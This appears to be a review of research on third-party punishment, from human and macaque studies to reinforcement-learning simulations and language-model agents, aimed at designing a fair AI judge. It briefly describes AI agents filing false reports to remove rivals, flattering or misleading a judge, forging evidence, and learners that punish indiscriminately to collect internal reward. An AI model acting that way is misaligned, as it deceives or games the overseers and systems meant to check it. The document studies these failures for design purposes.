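Every member of the group loses something when someone free rides, so this punishment could still be retaliation. Fehr and Fischbacher let someone who had lost nothing punish. In their dictator game, one player had 100 points and could give up to 50 of them to a second player, who had none and no say in the transfer. A third player had 50 points and could spend them on punishing the dictator, who lost 3 points for each point spent.

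Roughly 60% of the 22 third players punished the dictator at each transfer below 50. If the dictator gave nothing, the third players spent 14 points on average, which took 42 from the dictator. A dictator who gave nothing could therefore still expect to keep 58 points, slightly more than the 50 or so kept by one who shared equally.

Fehr and Fischbacher then had bystanders watch a prisoner's dilemma. Two players each had 10 points, which they could keep or pass to the other, and the experimenter tripled any points passed on. Defecting (keeping the points) always earned 10 points more than cooperating. Of 24 bystanders, 11 punished a player who defected against a cooperator, but only 5 punished a defector whose partner had also defected.

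In a further experiment with 94 people, players could punish either their own partner or somebody in another group. Fehr and Fischbacher arranged the groups so that no two people could agree to punish each other's partners. The table shows the average number of points that defectors and cooperators lost to punishment. Defecting gains a player 10 points, so punishment removes that advantage only if defectors lose at least 10 points more than cooperators.

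| Who punishes | What the target's partner did | Loss if the target defects | Loss if the target cooperates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander outside the game | Cooperated | 10.06 | 0.25 | 9.81 |
| Bystander outside the game | Defected | 1.75 | 0.19 | 1.56 |
| Player from another group | Cooperated | 9.27 | 1.77 | 7.50 |
| Player from another group | Defected | 4.29 | 2.07 | 2.22 |
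| The target's own partner | Usually cooperated | 25.20 | 2.01 | 23.19 |

Only the partner's punishment deterred defection. Outsiders distinguished well between defectors and cooperators, but they spent too little to deter anyone from defecting. Carpenter and Matthews note in *Norm Enforcement* that this may be because each case had only one third party. Two players from other groups who each behaved like the ones in the table would have taken 15 points more from a defector than from a cooperator, although people might spend less if they expected someone else to punish too. An operator who installs a judge can make up for low spending by setting a larger fine. If each point spent had taken 4 points from the target instead of 3, the same spending by a single player from another group would have made up the shortfall.

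The bystanders were fair in some respects. In a version of the dictator game where each bystander had also received money from a different dictator, the amount they received did not significantly affect how they punished. But their own conduct mattered in the prisoner's dilemma, where 68% of those who had cooperated punished an outsider who exploited a cooperator, compared with 40% of those who had defected.

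These experiments show that many people will pay to punish on behalf of a stranger, but they provide much weaker evidence that the prospect of such punishment restrains anyone. Dictators who knew that a third player could punish them gave 24.5 points on average. Fehr and Fischbacher describe this as similar to what people give in ordinary dictator games, around 20% of the money. They ran no version without the third player, so it is unclear whether the threat caused the small difference. The dictators may have been right not to worry much about punishment, since they still earned more by giving less than half.

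### Punishing people who cooperate

A few students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment punished people who had contributed more than average. When asked why this might happen, students suggested mistakes, a wish to earn more than others, and revenge. Students seeking revenge could easily punish the wrong person because they didn't know who had punished them.

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, found that such punishment was much more common in some places than in others. They ran the same public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and one token spent on punishment took three from the target. Here are the average contributions in six of the cities, again out of 20:

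| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment led to an at least weakly significant increase in contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and no significant change in the other five. Contributions declined almost everywhere without punishment but held steady or rose in every city with it, although their levels differed greatly between cities.

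The cities differed little in how severely people punished those who contributed less than themselves, but a great deal in how severely they punished those who contributed as much or more, which Herrmann and colleagues counted as antisocial punishment. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions (a rank correlation of −0.90), and low contributors there responded less to being punished. They had less reason to contribute more if generous people were punished too.

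The measure is slightly too broad because it includes free riders punishing other free riders who contributed the same amount. But such cases cannot explain the whole pattern, since in some cities people punished those who had contributed far more than they had.

Herrmann and colleagues think revenge explains much of the antisocial punishment. Across the cities as a whole, the more punishment people received in one round, the more they punished equal or higher contributors in the next. People seeking revenge had reason to target high contributors, who were the most likely to have punished them. Even if a central judge did all the punishing, agents could still take revenge on anyone they thought had complained to it.

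People punished cooperators more in countries with a weaker rule of law and in countries where more people excuse tax evasion and fare dodging. This correlation comes from a few countries that also differ in many other ways, so it cannot show that better courts would reduce such antisocial punishment. Herrmann and colleagues nevertheless treat the harm from antisocial punishment as a reason for states to take over punishment from private individuals.

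Students are also a narrow sample of people. In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006) studied 1,762 adults in 15 populations, including foragers in Tanzania, herders in Kenya, fishing villages in Colombia and residents of Missouri. Their third-party game resembled Fehr and Fischbacher's, and the stake was a day's local wage. The third player received half a day's wage and could pay a fifth of that to take 30% of the stake from a stingy dictator.

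In every population, more people punished as the dictator's offer fell from half towards nothing. Overall, two thirds of the third players punished a dictator who gave nothing, but the share was about 28% among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza of Tanzania, and over 90% among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya. Differences between populations accounted for 38% of the variation in how people punished, while age, sex, education, income and wealth explained little of it. In another comparison, Henrich and Henrich's *Fairness Without Punishment* found that villagers in Fiji were substantially less willing to punish than students in Atlanta playing the same games.

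The fine in the Henrich game was too small to make selfishness unprofitable in any population studied. A dictator who kept everything and was certain to pay the fine still had 70% of the stake, more than the 50% left after an equal split. The game therefore measures how willing people are to punish, but it is not a strong test of deterrence. Populations that punished more also gave more in a separate dictator game without punishment, as Henrich and colleagues expected if the two traits evolved together. This correlation is equally consistent with punishment making people more generous and with generous people becoming more inclined to punish.

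Some populations also rejected generous offers in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other rejects it. In six of the 14 non-student populations, people became more likely to reject offers as the offers rose above half. Henrich and colleagues argue that these people had not misunderstood the game. A judge trained on human verdicts could therefore learn different norms depending on who gave the verdicts, including norms that penalize an agent for being unusually helpful.

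### Higher contributions and lower earnings

*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) provides the best current evidence on when peer punishment helps. Earlier researchers usually varied one or two features of the game, but Alsobay and colleagues varied 14 at once, including group size, number of rounds, what players could see, whether they could talk to each other, and how much punishment cost. They recruited 7,100 people online to play pairs of games that were identical except that one allowed punishment. They first tried a wide range of settings once each, then picked 20 new settings at random, preregistered their plans, and ran 8 to 12 trials of each version.

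Punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had in the first set of games, and from 74% to 82% in the second. The increase was much smaller than in Zurich, where students contributed at most 38% on average without punishment. The online players contributed far more without punishment, so there was less room for punishment to raise contributions.

Alsobay and colleagues scored each group's earnings on a scale where 0 is what a group earns when nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns when everyone contributes everything. Punishment lowered the average score from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first set and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, although the second drop narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The effect varied widely between settings. In the second set, punishment cut the score from 0.72 to 0.40 in one setting and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in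 another.

Alsobay and colleagues trained a statistical model on the first set of games and used it to predict the second. The most important feature was whether players could chat. When the researchers scrambled the information about chat, the model's prediction error rose by 60%, compared with 18% for the next feature, which was whether the money started in the common pot or in private hands. Longer games made punishment more effective, but only if players could talk. The researchers suggest that talking helps groups agree on what they expect of each other and on whom to punish, though the study did not test this.

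The damage done per coin spent on punishment hardly helped with prediction. This is surprising because, under the deterrence condition, a larger fine can make up for a smaller chance of being caught. But people choose whom to punish and how often, so a more damaging fine does not necessarily deter more free riders, and it destroys more earnings when used. Alsobay and colleagues also warn that the result may come from a flaw in their model.

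Fifty-three academics and 500 laypeople predicted the same results. On average, both groups did about as well as someone who always guessed the average outcome of the earlier games, and none of the 553 people beat the model. Anyone who adds punishment to a system of AI agents should therefore measure its effect on their total output rather than assume that punishment works. However, all these games used peer punishment, so the results may not carry over to a central judge.

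### Bystanders outside the laboratory

Fehr and Fischbacher's bystanders had little to do except decide how much to punish. They also had to state in advance how they would respond to each possible action by a player. Fehr and Fischbacher worried that deciding in advance would dampen the bystanders' emotions and possibly reduce punishment. Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013), in *Do Humans Really Punish Altruistically?*, argued that it inflates punishment, because people overestimate how angry they would be if the event happened. In their own experiment, victims of unfair treatment punished the person responsible, but witnesses did not. The witnesses mostly reported envy of the unfair person's gains, and little moral anger.

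Envy could explain some of Fehr and Fischbacher's results, because a dictator who gave little was richer than the bystander, and so was a player who exploited a cooperator. Envy cannot explain why 5 of 24 bystanders punished when both players had defected, since the bystander was then richer than either of them. Those five provide the clearest evidence of disinterested punishment in that experiment, but they punished weakly, spending only about 2.8 points on each defector, compared with 7.3 among the 11 who punished a player for exploiting a cooperator.

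Pedersen, McAuliffe and McCullough (2018), in *The Unresponsive Avenger*, studied responses to insults, which are closer than stinginess to the hostile language in debates among AI agents. In five experiments, people could punish someone who had insulted them, a friend or a stranger. They punished those who insulted them and, to a lesser extent, those who insulted their friends. Witnesses to the insult of a stranger felt somewhat angry but generally didn't punish. They punished in only one experiment, where the researchers thought they might have wanted to avoid disapproval from other bystanders.

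Field experiments suggest that some people do intervene when strangers break rules. In *Norm Enforcement in the City* (2012), Balafoutas and Nikiforakis had actors break rules of public conduct in the main subway station in Athens. Some passengers reproached them, but most did nothing. In *Direct and Indirect Punishment Among Strangers in the Field* (2014), Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach also gave bystanders a chance to refuse help to the offender. With that option, bystanders confronted the offender less often, so refusing help partly replaced open punishment.

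The same three researchers reported in *Altruistic Punishment Does Not Increase with the Severity of Norm Violations in the Field* (2016) that people were no more likely to punish a serious violation than a minor one, and that they worried more about retaliation when the violation was serious. In Fehr and Fischbacher's laboratory, where nobody could retaliate, punishment increased steadily with the seriousness of the offence. The two results are compatible if people want punishment to fit the offence but care more about their own safety.

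The dispute is partly about what it means when only a minority of bystanders intervene. This can be evidence both that third-party punishment exists and that nobody should rely on it. The second point matters more for restraining aggression, because an attacker outside the laboratory could expect most witnesses to do nothing. That is a reason to appoint somebody whose job is to respond.

### Enforcers with a mandate

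People may dislike the idea of punishment and still choose to live under it. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let 84 people choose before each of 30 rounds between a community where members could sanction each other and one where they could not. Only about a third chose the community with sanctions at the start, but by the end nearly everyone had joined it, and they contributed almost everything they had.

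Members still punished one another, so this experiment concerns consent to punishment more than the merits of a central enforcer. People also chose which community to join. If the first to join were unusually willing to cooperate and punish, the result applies to groups founded by such people, and a community that imposed sanctions on a random group might do worse.

In *Centralized Sanctioning and Legitimate Authority Promote Cooperation in Humans*, Baldassarri and Grossman (2011) studied a central enforcer using a public goods game with 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer cooperatives. They gave a single monitor the power to punish. Some groups elected their monitor, and others got one by lottery. Farmers contributed more when there was a monitor, and they responded more to an elected monitor than to one chosen at random.

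Baldassarri and Grossman attribute the extra contributions to the legitimacy of an elected monitor. Because they decided which groups would hold elections, they can attribute the difference to how the monitor was selected. It is harder to separate legitimacy from the other effects of an election. For example, voters may choose more capable monitors, or they may see the vote as a sign that their neighbours intend to cooperate. The farmers already belonged to real cooperatives with leaders and a shared history, which makes the experiment more realistic but leaves open whether strangers would respond the same way.

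An enforcer can abuse its power by taking bribes. Milgrom and colleagues' model of medieval trade left unsolved the problem of a judge who takes bribes from cheats. *Corrupting Cooperation and How Anti-Corruption Strategies May Backfire* (Muthukrishna, Francois and colleagues, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment on a similar problem. A leader could punish members who failed to contribute to a common pot, and in some games members could also offer the leader a bribe. Allowing bribes reduced contributions by 25%.

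Giving leaders more power to punish reduced contributions in this experiment, although it increases them in ordinary experiments with a punishing institution. A member has more reason to bribe a leader who can do more harm, and money spent on bribes does not go into the pot. Transparency and giving leaders a stake in the pot helped in some conditions, but reduced contributions further when leaders were weak and the pot yielded little. Participants who had grown up in more corrupt countries accepted more bribes, although this comparison, like Herrmann's comparison of cities, was observational.

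The two experiments are a reason to be careful about letting an AI judge impose heavier fines. Heavier fines give agents more reason to influence the judge, even though they are the obvious remedy when it misses many attacks. Agents may be able to influence it without money, by flattering it, misleading it or offering to help it with another task.

### Policing among macaques

Almost all of these experiments measure contributions, sharing or willingness to punish. The most direct evidence on whether an impartial enforcer reduces aggression comes from monkeys. In a captive group of 84 pigtailed macaques, a few powerful males regularly broke up fights between others without taking sides, a behavior biologists call policing.

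Flack, Krakauer and de Waal reported in *Robustness Mechanisms in Primate Societies* (2005) that when they temporarily removed these males, conflict and aggression increased, while friendly contact and reconciliation after fights declined. In *Policing Stabilizes Construction of Social Niches in Primates* (2006), Flack, Girvan and colleagues reported that without the policing males, the remaining monkeys groomed, played and sat with fewer partners, and their social networks became smaller and less varied.

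Policing worked even though the males spent little of their time on it. The monkeys may have fought less because they expected a powerful male to step in, much as the Zurich students contributed more before anyone had punished them. Monkeys in the calmer group could also interact more widely, because approaching animals other than their close companions was less likely to start a fight.

The experiment has a serious weakness as evidence about policing, because removing the males also removed high-ranking animals, which could have unsettled the group even if these males had never broken up a fight. Flack and colleagues chose this group partly because a few animals did most of the policing and could be removed without disrupting other forms of control. But the researchers could not keep the males in place and switch off only their policing, as an experimenter could with a software judge. They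 also studied only one group of monkeys. The experiment still supports the idea that a neutral party can reduce aggression without fining anyone, because these males mainly stopped fights in progress.

### Human dispositions behind the results

The experiments that varied only whether punishment was available support a causal claim about adding punishment to a game, but they do not separate the reasons people respond to it. People who see that others can punish them may respond to the expected loss, to shame, or to learning that others disapprove. An artificial agent might respond to only some of these, so the same fine could affect it very differently.

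Anger is probably the easiest to do without. It helps to explain why people pay to punish, and Fehr and Fischbacher's participants reported feelings that matched the pattern of their punishments, although these self-reports cannot prove that the feelings caused the punishments. An operator can instead instruct a judge to examine every case and fine offenders. If the agents also lack anger, they will have less reason to take revenge, which would remove a major source of antisocial punishment. It takes separate experiments to show whether language models that learned from human writing behave this way.

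Bystanders sometimes punish to look good to other bystanders, and offenders may behave better because they dislike being seen to cheat. Fehr and Gächter found that punishment was effective even when players could not build a reputation. But a judge that only comments relies mostly on offenders caring about their reputation. Its remarks might embarrass a person into behaving better, while an AI agent that expects no consequences could continue as before.

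Acceptance of authority may be the hardest disposition to replace. Ugandan farmers gave more weight to a monitor they had elected, and macaques yield to males they already recognize as powerful. An AI agent may never have agreed to a judge's authority, and its instructions may come from a user who has not heard of the judge. The operator could compensate by controlling the agents' accounts and computing resources, so that a ruling takes effect whether or not an agent accepts it.

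## Sanctions in software agent systems and learning simulations

An operator who controls every agent's account can often make an offence impossible instead of punishing it. Designers of multi-agent systems, in which several independent programs interact, built this idea into electronic institutions, where agents can affect each other only through an interface that enforces the rules. In an electronic auction, for example, the interface can refuse a bid from an agent that has run out of money.

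Prevention fails when a rule takes judgement to apply or when agents can get around the interface. A filter cannot reliably distinguish a misleading message from an honest one, and an agent with access to the server may not need the interface. In these cases, the institution has to respond after the offence. Nardin and colleagues (2016) define a sanction broadly, as a positive or negative reaction to an agent that meets or violates an expectation. Their typology sorts sanctions by features such as issuer and purpose. A court's fine is a formal sanction, while a trading partner's snub is an informal one, and either might be meant to punish an agent or to guide it towards better conduct.

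Pitt and colleagues took their rules from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities avoid ruining shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. Ostrom found lasting arrangements tend to have clear membership, rules that suit local conditions and that users can help change, monitoring, penalties that start small and grow, and cheap ways to settle disputes. Pitt and colleagues wrote six of her eight principles in the event calculus, a logical language for stating how events change what is true. A program can then determine from a log of events who may draw on a resource and who has broken a rule.

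### One overdraw, from detection to appeal

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, had language-model agents share a fishery that started with 3,000 fish and a regeneration rate of 0.3. Suppose that ten agents fish there and that the lake can hold 6,000 fish. A stock of *N* fish then grows each season by

0.3 *N* (1 − *N*/6,000)

which is 450 fish at the start. If each agent takes its quota of 45, the stock stays at 3,000. One agent takes 75. The lake ends the season only 30 fish short, but if all ten agents took 75 every season, they would empty it in the eighth.

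The operator first has to detect the overdraw. Counting the remaining fish would reveal it only if the count were accurate to within 30 and breeding varied little from year to year. A log of withdrawals is more reliable, and software systems can usually keep one.

After finding a shortfall, the operator still has to work out which agent caused it. If the log records each catch under an account name, the operator can see which account took 75, but another agent may have used that account.

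Adjudication settles whether the catch broke a rule, since the agent may, for example, have had permission to take extra fish after a poor season. In the simplest mechanism Ye and Steinhardt tried, any report got its target removed immediately without adjudication, and misaligned agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors.

If the judge finds against the agent, it has to choose a sanction. The agent gained 30 fish, so a judge that catches 80% of offenders and wrongly fines 10% of innocent agents needs a fine of about 43 fish to deter overdrawing, because (0.8 − 0.1) × 43 is just over 30. The judge could subtract the fine from the agent's next quota and leave those fish in the lake. But the quota is only 45 fish, so a much less accurate judge could not deter overdrawing with one season's quota. Ostrom's graduated penalties also conflict somewhat with deterrence. A warning for a first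 offence protects agents that made an honest mistake or were wrongly blamed, but it does not deter an agent that plans to leave after one season or return under a new name.

Graduated penalties require a record of earlier offences, and this record can cover accusers as well as offenders. Ye and Steinhardt's more robust mechanisms estimate each agent's reliability over time and penalize it more heavily for repeated false reports.

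Finally, the agent can appeal, perhaps by showing that another program used its account. Suppose appeals overturn 80% of wrongful fines but also 10% of deserved ones. The chance that an offender pays then falls from 0.8 to 0.72, and the chance that an innocent agent pays falls from 0.1 to 0.02. The difference is still 0.7, so the same fine still deters overdrawing, but an innocent agent's average loss falls from 4.3 fish a season to 0.9. The appeal needs fresh evidence or a different judge, since a program that rereads the same log is likely to make the same mistake.

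### Agents that learn to shoot

These designs specify what happens to an offender but not how agents will react. Researchers have studied reactions in simulations where agents start with no strategy and learn from reward. A common method is Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward it can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it corrects the estimate:

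*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received, and the maximum is its estimate for the best action *a*′ in the next situation *s*′. γ is the weight on future reward, and α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. In a deep Q-network, a neural network computes the estimates, so the agent can handle situations it has never met.

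Leibo and colleagues trained two independent deep Q-networks for 40 million steps in Gathering, the game in which agents collect apples and can shoot each other out of play. They varied how quickly apples grew back and how long an agent stayed out after two hits. The agents learned to shoot more when apples were scarce and when a rival stayed out for longer.

In Gathering, either agent can exclude the other by shooting it, regardless of how it has behaved, so a peaceful agent is no safer than an aggressive one. A longer exclusion gives the agent that shoots first more time alone with the apples. In terms of the deterrence condition, this raises the gain from attacking without adding any penalty that depends on conduct. This is a reason not to give competing agents the power to remove each other.

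Agents with larger neural networks were more cooperative in Wolfpack, the hunting game, but more aggressive in Gathering, where attacking had no penalty. Leibo and colleagues attribute both results to the skill required, since hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples, and hunting with a partner is harder than hunting alone. Agents that gave more weight to the future also shot rivals more often, probably because removing a rival benefits the shooter only later.

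### Paying bystanders to punish

*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) compared punishment by partners with punishment by bystanders. Populations of five agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each agent learned with separate deep Q-networks for playing and punishing. In some populations, the two players decided after each round whether to punish each other. In others, two uninvolved agents, picked at random, each decided whether to punish one of the players. Some populations had both kinds of punishment, and in some, agents could also choose their partners.

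Punishing always cost 10 points and took 3 from the target. An agent that punished a defector received a bounty of either 7 or 12 points, depending on the version of the game, and an agent that punished a cooperator received nothing. The last column adds the two agents' gains and losses:

| | Punisher | Target | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing a defector, bounty of 7 | −3 | −3 | −6 |
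| Punishing a defector, bounty of 12 | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Punishing a cooperator | −10 | −3 | −13 |

With the smaller bounty, no population learned to punish or settled into cooperation. Agents gained reputation for punishing defectors, and in some versions they could choose partners by reputation, but this did not make up for the 3 points they lost. With the larger bounty, every population learned to cooperate. Second-order free riding was therefore a serious obstacle for these agents, and Dasgupta and Musolesi overcame it by giving them the larger bounty for punishing.

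Populations with bystander punishment ended up cooperating more than those in which only partners punished. Populations with both kinds cooperated most and got there fastest. But populations with partner punishment earned more in total, because their agents learned to stop punishing cooperators, which bystanders never fully learned to do. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation spread so quickly under bystander punishment that agents saw too few defectors to learn whom to punish. Each mistake reduced the two agents' combined earnings by 13 points, so even a few mistakes lowered the total considerably.

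The gap in cooperation may not come entirely from who did the punishing, because the populations also differed in what agents could see. Agents in the populations with bystander punishment could see their own and their partner's reputation when deciding whether to cooperate, while agents with only partner punishment could not. Dasgupta and Musolesi gave each type of population the information that had worked best for it in earlier tests, which is a reasonable way to compare each system at its best.

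The bystanders were players in the same population, not fair judges. The simulation itself was in effect a perfect judge, which labelled every act and rewarded bystanders who chose to carry out just punishments. Dasgupta and Musolesi take their results as further evidence that third-party punishment drove the evolution of large-scale human cooperation, but five networks rewarded for punishing are weak evidence for that. For a system of AI agents, the simulation better supports a narrower conclusion, that bystanders can learn to enforce a rule if someone reliable identifies offences and makes enforcement worthwhile.

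Third parties can also affect cooperation without punishing anyone. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) lists leaders and loners (agents that stay out of the game) among the third parties that promote cooperation between learning agents.

### Learning whom the group punishes

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the agents had to work out from one another's punishments what the group disapproved of, without a perfect judge to label offences.

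In the first of their two games, agents plant and eat red, green or blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so everyone does better if the group settles on one colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. An agent can also leave the planting to others and only eat. In the second game, apples grow only if the agents concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution, and again each agent would rather eat than work.

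Any agent can fire a beam at any other within range. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark lasts deducts 10 points from the target and removes it for another 25 steps. Agents also change colour according to their recent work, so others can recognize a free rider without having watched it.

The agents learn by A3C, an actor-critic method that adjusts the probability of each action directly and uses a separate estimate of future reward to assess how well the action turned out. Vinitsky and colleagues had each agent also train a classifier, a network that predicts from what the agent sees whether the group would punish another agent in view. The classifier learns from every decision to punish or not, including those the agent did not witness. They also gave the agent a small internal reward for punishing when its classifier predicts disapproval,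 and an internal penalty twice as large for punishing when the classifier does not.

Groups with these additions earned more in both games than groups of ordinary A3C agents, and they were better at settling on one colour or one kind of pollution. They shot about as often as the ordinary agents in the berry game and more often in the pollution game, so the gains must have come from a change in whom the agents shot and when. Leibo and colleagues measured aggressiveness by counting beam shots, and by that measure the norm did not restrain these agents.

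The norms were also partly accidental. If agents happened to plant blue berries early on and shot those who planted nothing, the classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved, and the group could settle on a colour that no agent preferred. Arbitrary rules may still be useful. Dasgupta and Musolesi describe an experiment by Köster and colleagues in which agents carried out fewer unjust punishments when their community also had "silly rules" with no benefit of their own, apparently because the extra rules made it easier to learn which acts deserved punishment.

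Vinitsky and colleagues then removed parts of the design. When agents learned only from punishments they had observed themselves, they earned less than with public records but still more than ordinary A3C agents. When the classifiers kept learning throughout training instead of stopping early on, earnings rose sharply and then collapsed. Agents still occasionally shot cooperators at random, and the classifiers may have come to treat these accidents as the norm. Or the classifiers may have stopped classifying free riding as disapproved of once it became rare. A judge that keeps retraining on its own past verdicts could develop either problem.

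*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested the same design in another game and got a much worse result. In the Coin Game, two agents on a small grid earn 1 point for any coin they pick up, but picking up a coin of the other agent's colour makes that agent lose 2 points. Agents with classifiers learned to punish every action, collected the internal reward for doing so, and never learned to collect coins. With only two agents, the "group" that decides what deserves punishment is just the two rivals, which may have made this outcome more likely. The result still shows the danger of rewarding a judge for agreeing with earlier verdicts.

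Tang and colleagues propose a different form of peer punishment. Each agent trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would hurt it most, then fines actions in proportion to the predicted harm. If the fines do not make the other agent defect less often, the punishing agent reduces its punishment. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate in all four main games tested. Most standard learning methods failed when Tang and colleagues simply added a punishing action to the available moves.

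They also studied a public goods game in which each of five agents could contribute 1 unit, which the game tripled and shared equally. A contribution returns 0.6 to the agent that makes it, so withholding it gains 0.4. If each of the other four agents imposes a fine of δ, withholding should become unprofitable once 4δ exceeds 0.4, which means δ must exceed 0.1. In the simulations, a fine of 0.2 produced full cooperation only if punishing cost at most 0.4, while fines of 0.3 or more worked at every cost tried. The deterrence condition was therefore roughly right for these learning agents, but the fine needed a margin above the minimum when the cost of punishing was high.

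Reducing fines that don't work saves the punisher money, but it eventually lets a stubborn defector escape punishment. An agent that understood the rule could defect until the fines stopped. The agents also judge an action by how much it harms them, which is closer to retaliation than to fair judgment. A central judge could use the same proportional fines but keep punishing persistent offenders.

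### Stern-Judging and reputation

Agents can also sanction one another by refusing help. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, asked whether learning agents would cooperate if only their reputation was at stake, and whether a minority would share in the benefits. Each population had a majority group of 45 agents and a minority group of 5. In each interaction, one agent could give up 1 point so that another agent received 10. It knew whether the other agent had a good or bad reputation and whether they belonged to the same group.

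The agents learned by a simple form of Q-learning that used a table instead of a neural network. When an agent received help, it credited the benefit to its own last action towards a partner of the same kind. An agent that tended to receive help after helping would therefore learn to help again.

Smit and Santos fixed a norm for assigning reputations in each simulation. One was Stern-Judging, a strict norm under which refusing to help an agent with a bad reputation is good and helping one is bad. They measured fairness by dividing the average payoff of the worse-off group by that of the better-off group, so a value of 1 means the two averages are equal.

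Smit and Santos found that Stern-Judging produced high cooperation and high fairness when agents consulted a single public reputation for each agent, with only a 1% chance of misreading it. Pires and Santos found that cooperation nearly disappears under Stern-Judging when observers hold private opinions and fall into the punishment dilemma. A strict norm therefore seems to need a shared record, which a central judge could keep.

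The results were less fair when agents used Stern-Judging within their own group and Image Score between groups. Under Image Score, all help is good and all refusals are bad. Some populations still became cooperative and fair, but often only the majority benefited from cooperation. The combined rule is the same for both groups, but it affects them differently because 45 of a minority agent's 49 possible partners belong to the other group, compared with 5 of 49 for a majority agent. A judge could therefore apply such a rule impartially and still leave the minority worse off.

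### Peace through mutual threats

Agents might also leave each other alone out of fear. *Cooperation Via Intimidation* (Patrzyk and Takáč, 2017) simulates a population with no judge in which agents differ in strength. Pairs of agents play a prisoner's dilemma and can then fight, while eight others watch each pair. An agent cooperates with opponents it believes are stronger and defects against those it believes are weaker. After a fight, the loser and the observers remember the winner as tough and overestimate its strength from then on. They also tell a few other agents about the win.

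Agents inherit a fighting strategy. Pacifists never fight, avengers fight defectors, bullies fight cooperators and harassers fight everyone. Each generation lasts 200 rounds, and strategies that do well become more common in the next. Every simulation starts with only pacifists and runs for 2,000 generations.

Harassers did best, because beating weak agents that had cooperated was an easy way to look tough. Yet fights were rare. In one population of 50 where a tough reputation had a strong effect, both agents cooperated in 75% of games by the end, since each thought the other was stronger. When reputation had no effect, both cooperated in about 20% of games on average. In a population of 500, agents seldom met anyone they had heard of, so they judged each other's strength fairly accurately. Fights were still rare, but in 59% of games the stronger agent defected while the weaker one cooperated,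 and the weaker one often submitted afterwards.

Counting fights would therefore make the two populations look about equally peaceful, although agents in the larger one usually exploited each other. The simulation is a good counterexample to the claim that agents need a judge to avoid open conflict. It is weaker evidence that threats produce cooperation, because Patrzyk and Takáč assumed that frightened agents cooperate. Software agents could also lose the fear that prevents fights if they measured one another's abilities accurately or forgot past encounters.

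In a second model, some observers joined the fights. Agents called rangers attacked defectors, and agents called thugs attacked cooperators. Thugs always took over when rangers cooperated with everybody, and also in populations of 500, where rangers could not remember who had defected. In one such population, both agents defected in 98% of games. Rangers did better in populations of 50 or 100 if they refused to cooperate with known defectors, but took over in only 65% of runs. Small random differences early on often decided which side first became strong enough to intimidate everyone else.

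Bystanders who are free to take sides can end up enforcing aggression as firmly as peace. An operator can avoid leaving the outcome to chance by appointing a judge with fixed criteria, provided that no coalition of agents can overpower the judge.

### From learning agents to language models

A simulation can show that a mechanism is sufficient under stated rules. Dasgupta and Musolesi's bounty was enough to make their agents punish and cooperate, and mutual fear was enough to keep fights rare in Patrzyk and Takáč's populations. Researchers can also rerun a simulation with one rule changed, as Vinitsky and colleagues did, which is much harder with people or monkeys. But the result may depend on a detail that nobody thought to vary and that a real system may not share.

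Language models differ from these agents in ways that probably matter. The agents in Gathering knew only what millions of steps in that game had taught them. A language model has learned from human writing about courts, revenge and fair play, and it may first encounter a particular fine by reading about it in its instructions. It can also do things most of these simulations leave out, such as arguing with the judge or forging evidence.

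*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports on a language model trained by reinforcement learning on collective rewards. In a public goods game with a punishment stage, the model contributed 94–97% of its endowment throughout training. Without punishment, its contributions fell from 81% to 31% between two checkpoints.

However, punishing one agent may not teach other language models much. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed language models in simulated communities, such as a café, each with an arbitrary hidden rule, such as which door to use or how to queue. The other agents followed scripts, and a red cross appeared on any agent that broke the rule. After 200 steps of watching and acting, the best model completed its task without breaking the rule in only 55.3% of tests. Models sometimes changed their behavior after being sanctioned themselves, but they learned little from sanctions on others,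 and further training barely improved this.

Vinitsky and colleagues' agents, by contrast, did better when they could learn from everyone's punishments than when they could learn only from those they had seen. Punishing one offender to deter others may therefore work on agents built to learn from others' punishments but fail on language models. Li and colleagues deliberately hid the rule, so an operator can avoid part of the problem by telling every agent the judge's criteria in advance.

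## Debate experiments that added a fair judge

Language models can read a judge's comments, so a judge might influence them without fining anyone. Ma and colleagues tested this in the Hunger Game Debate, published in September 2025. Their study is probably still the most direct test of whether a fair judge restrains aggressive language-model agents.

### The survival prompt and the judges

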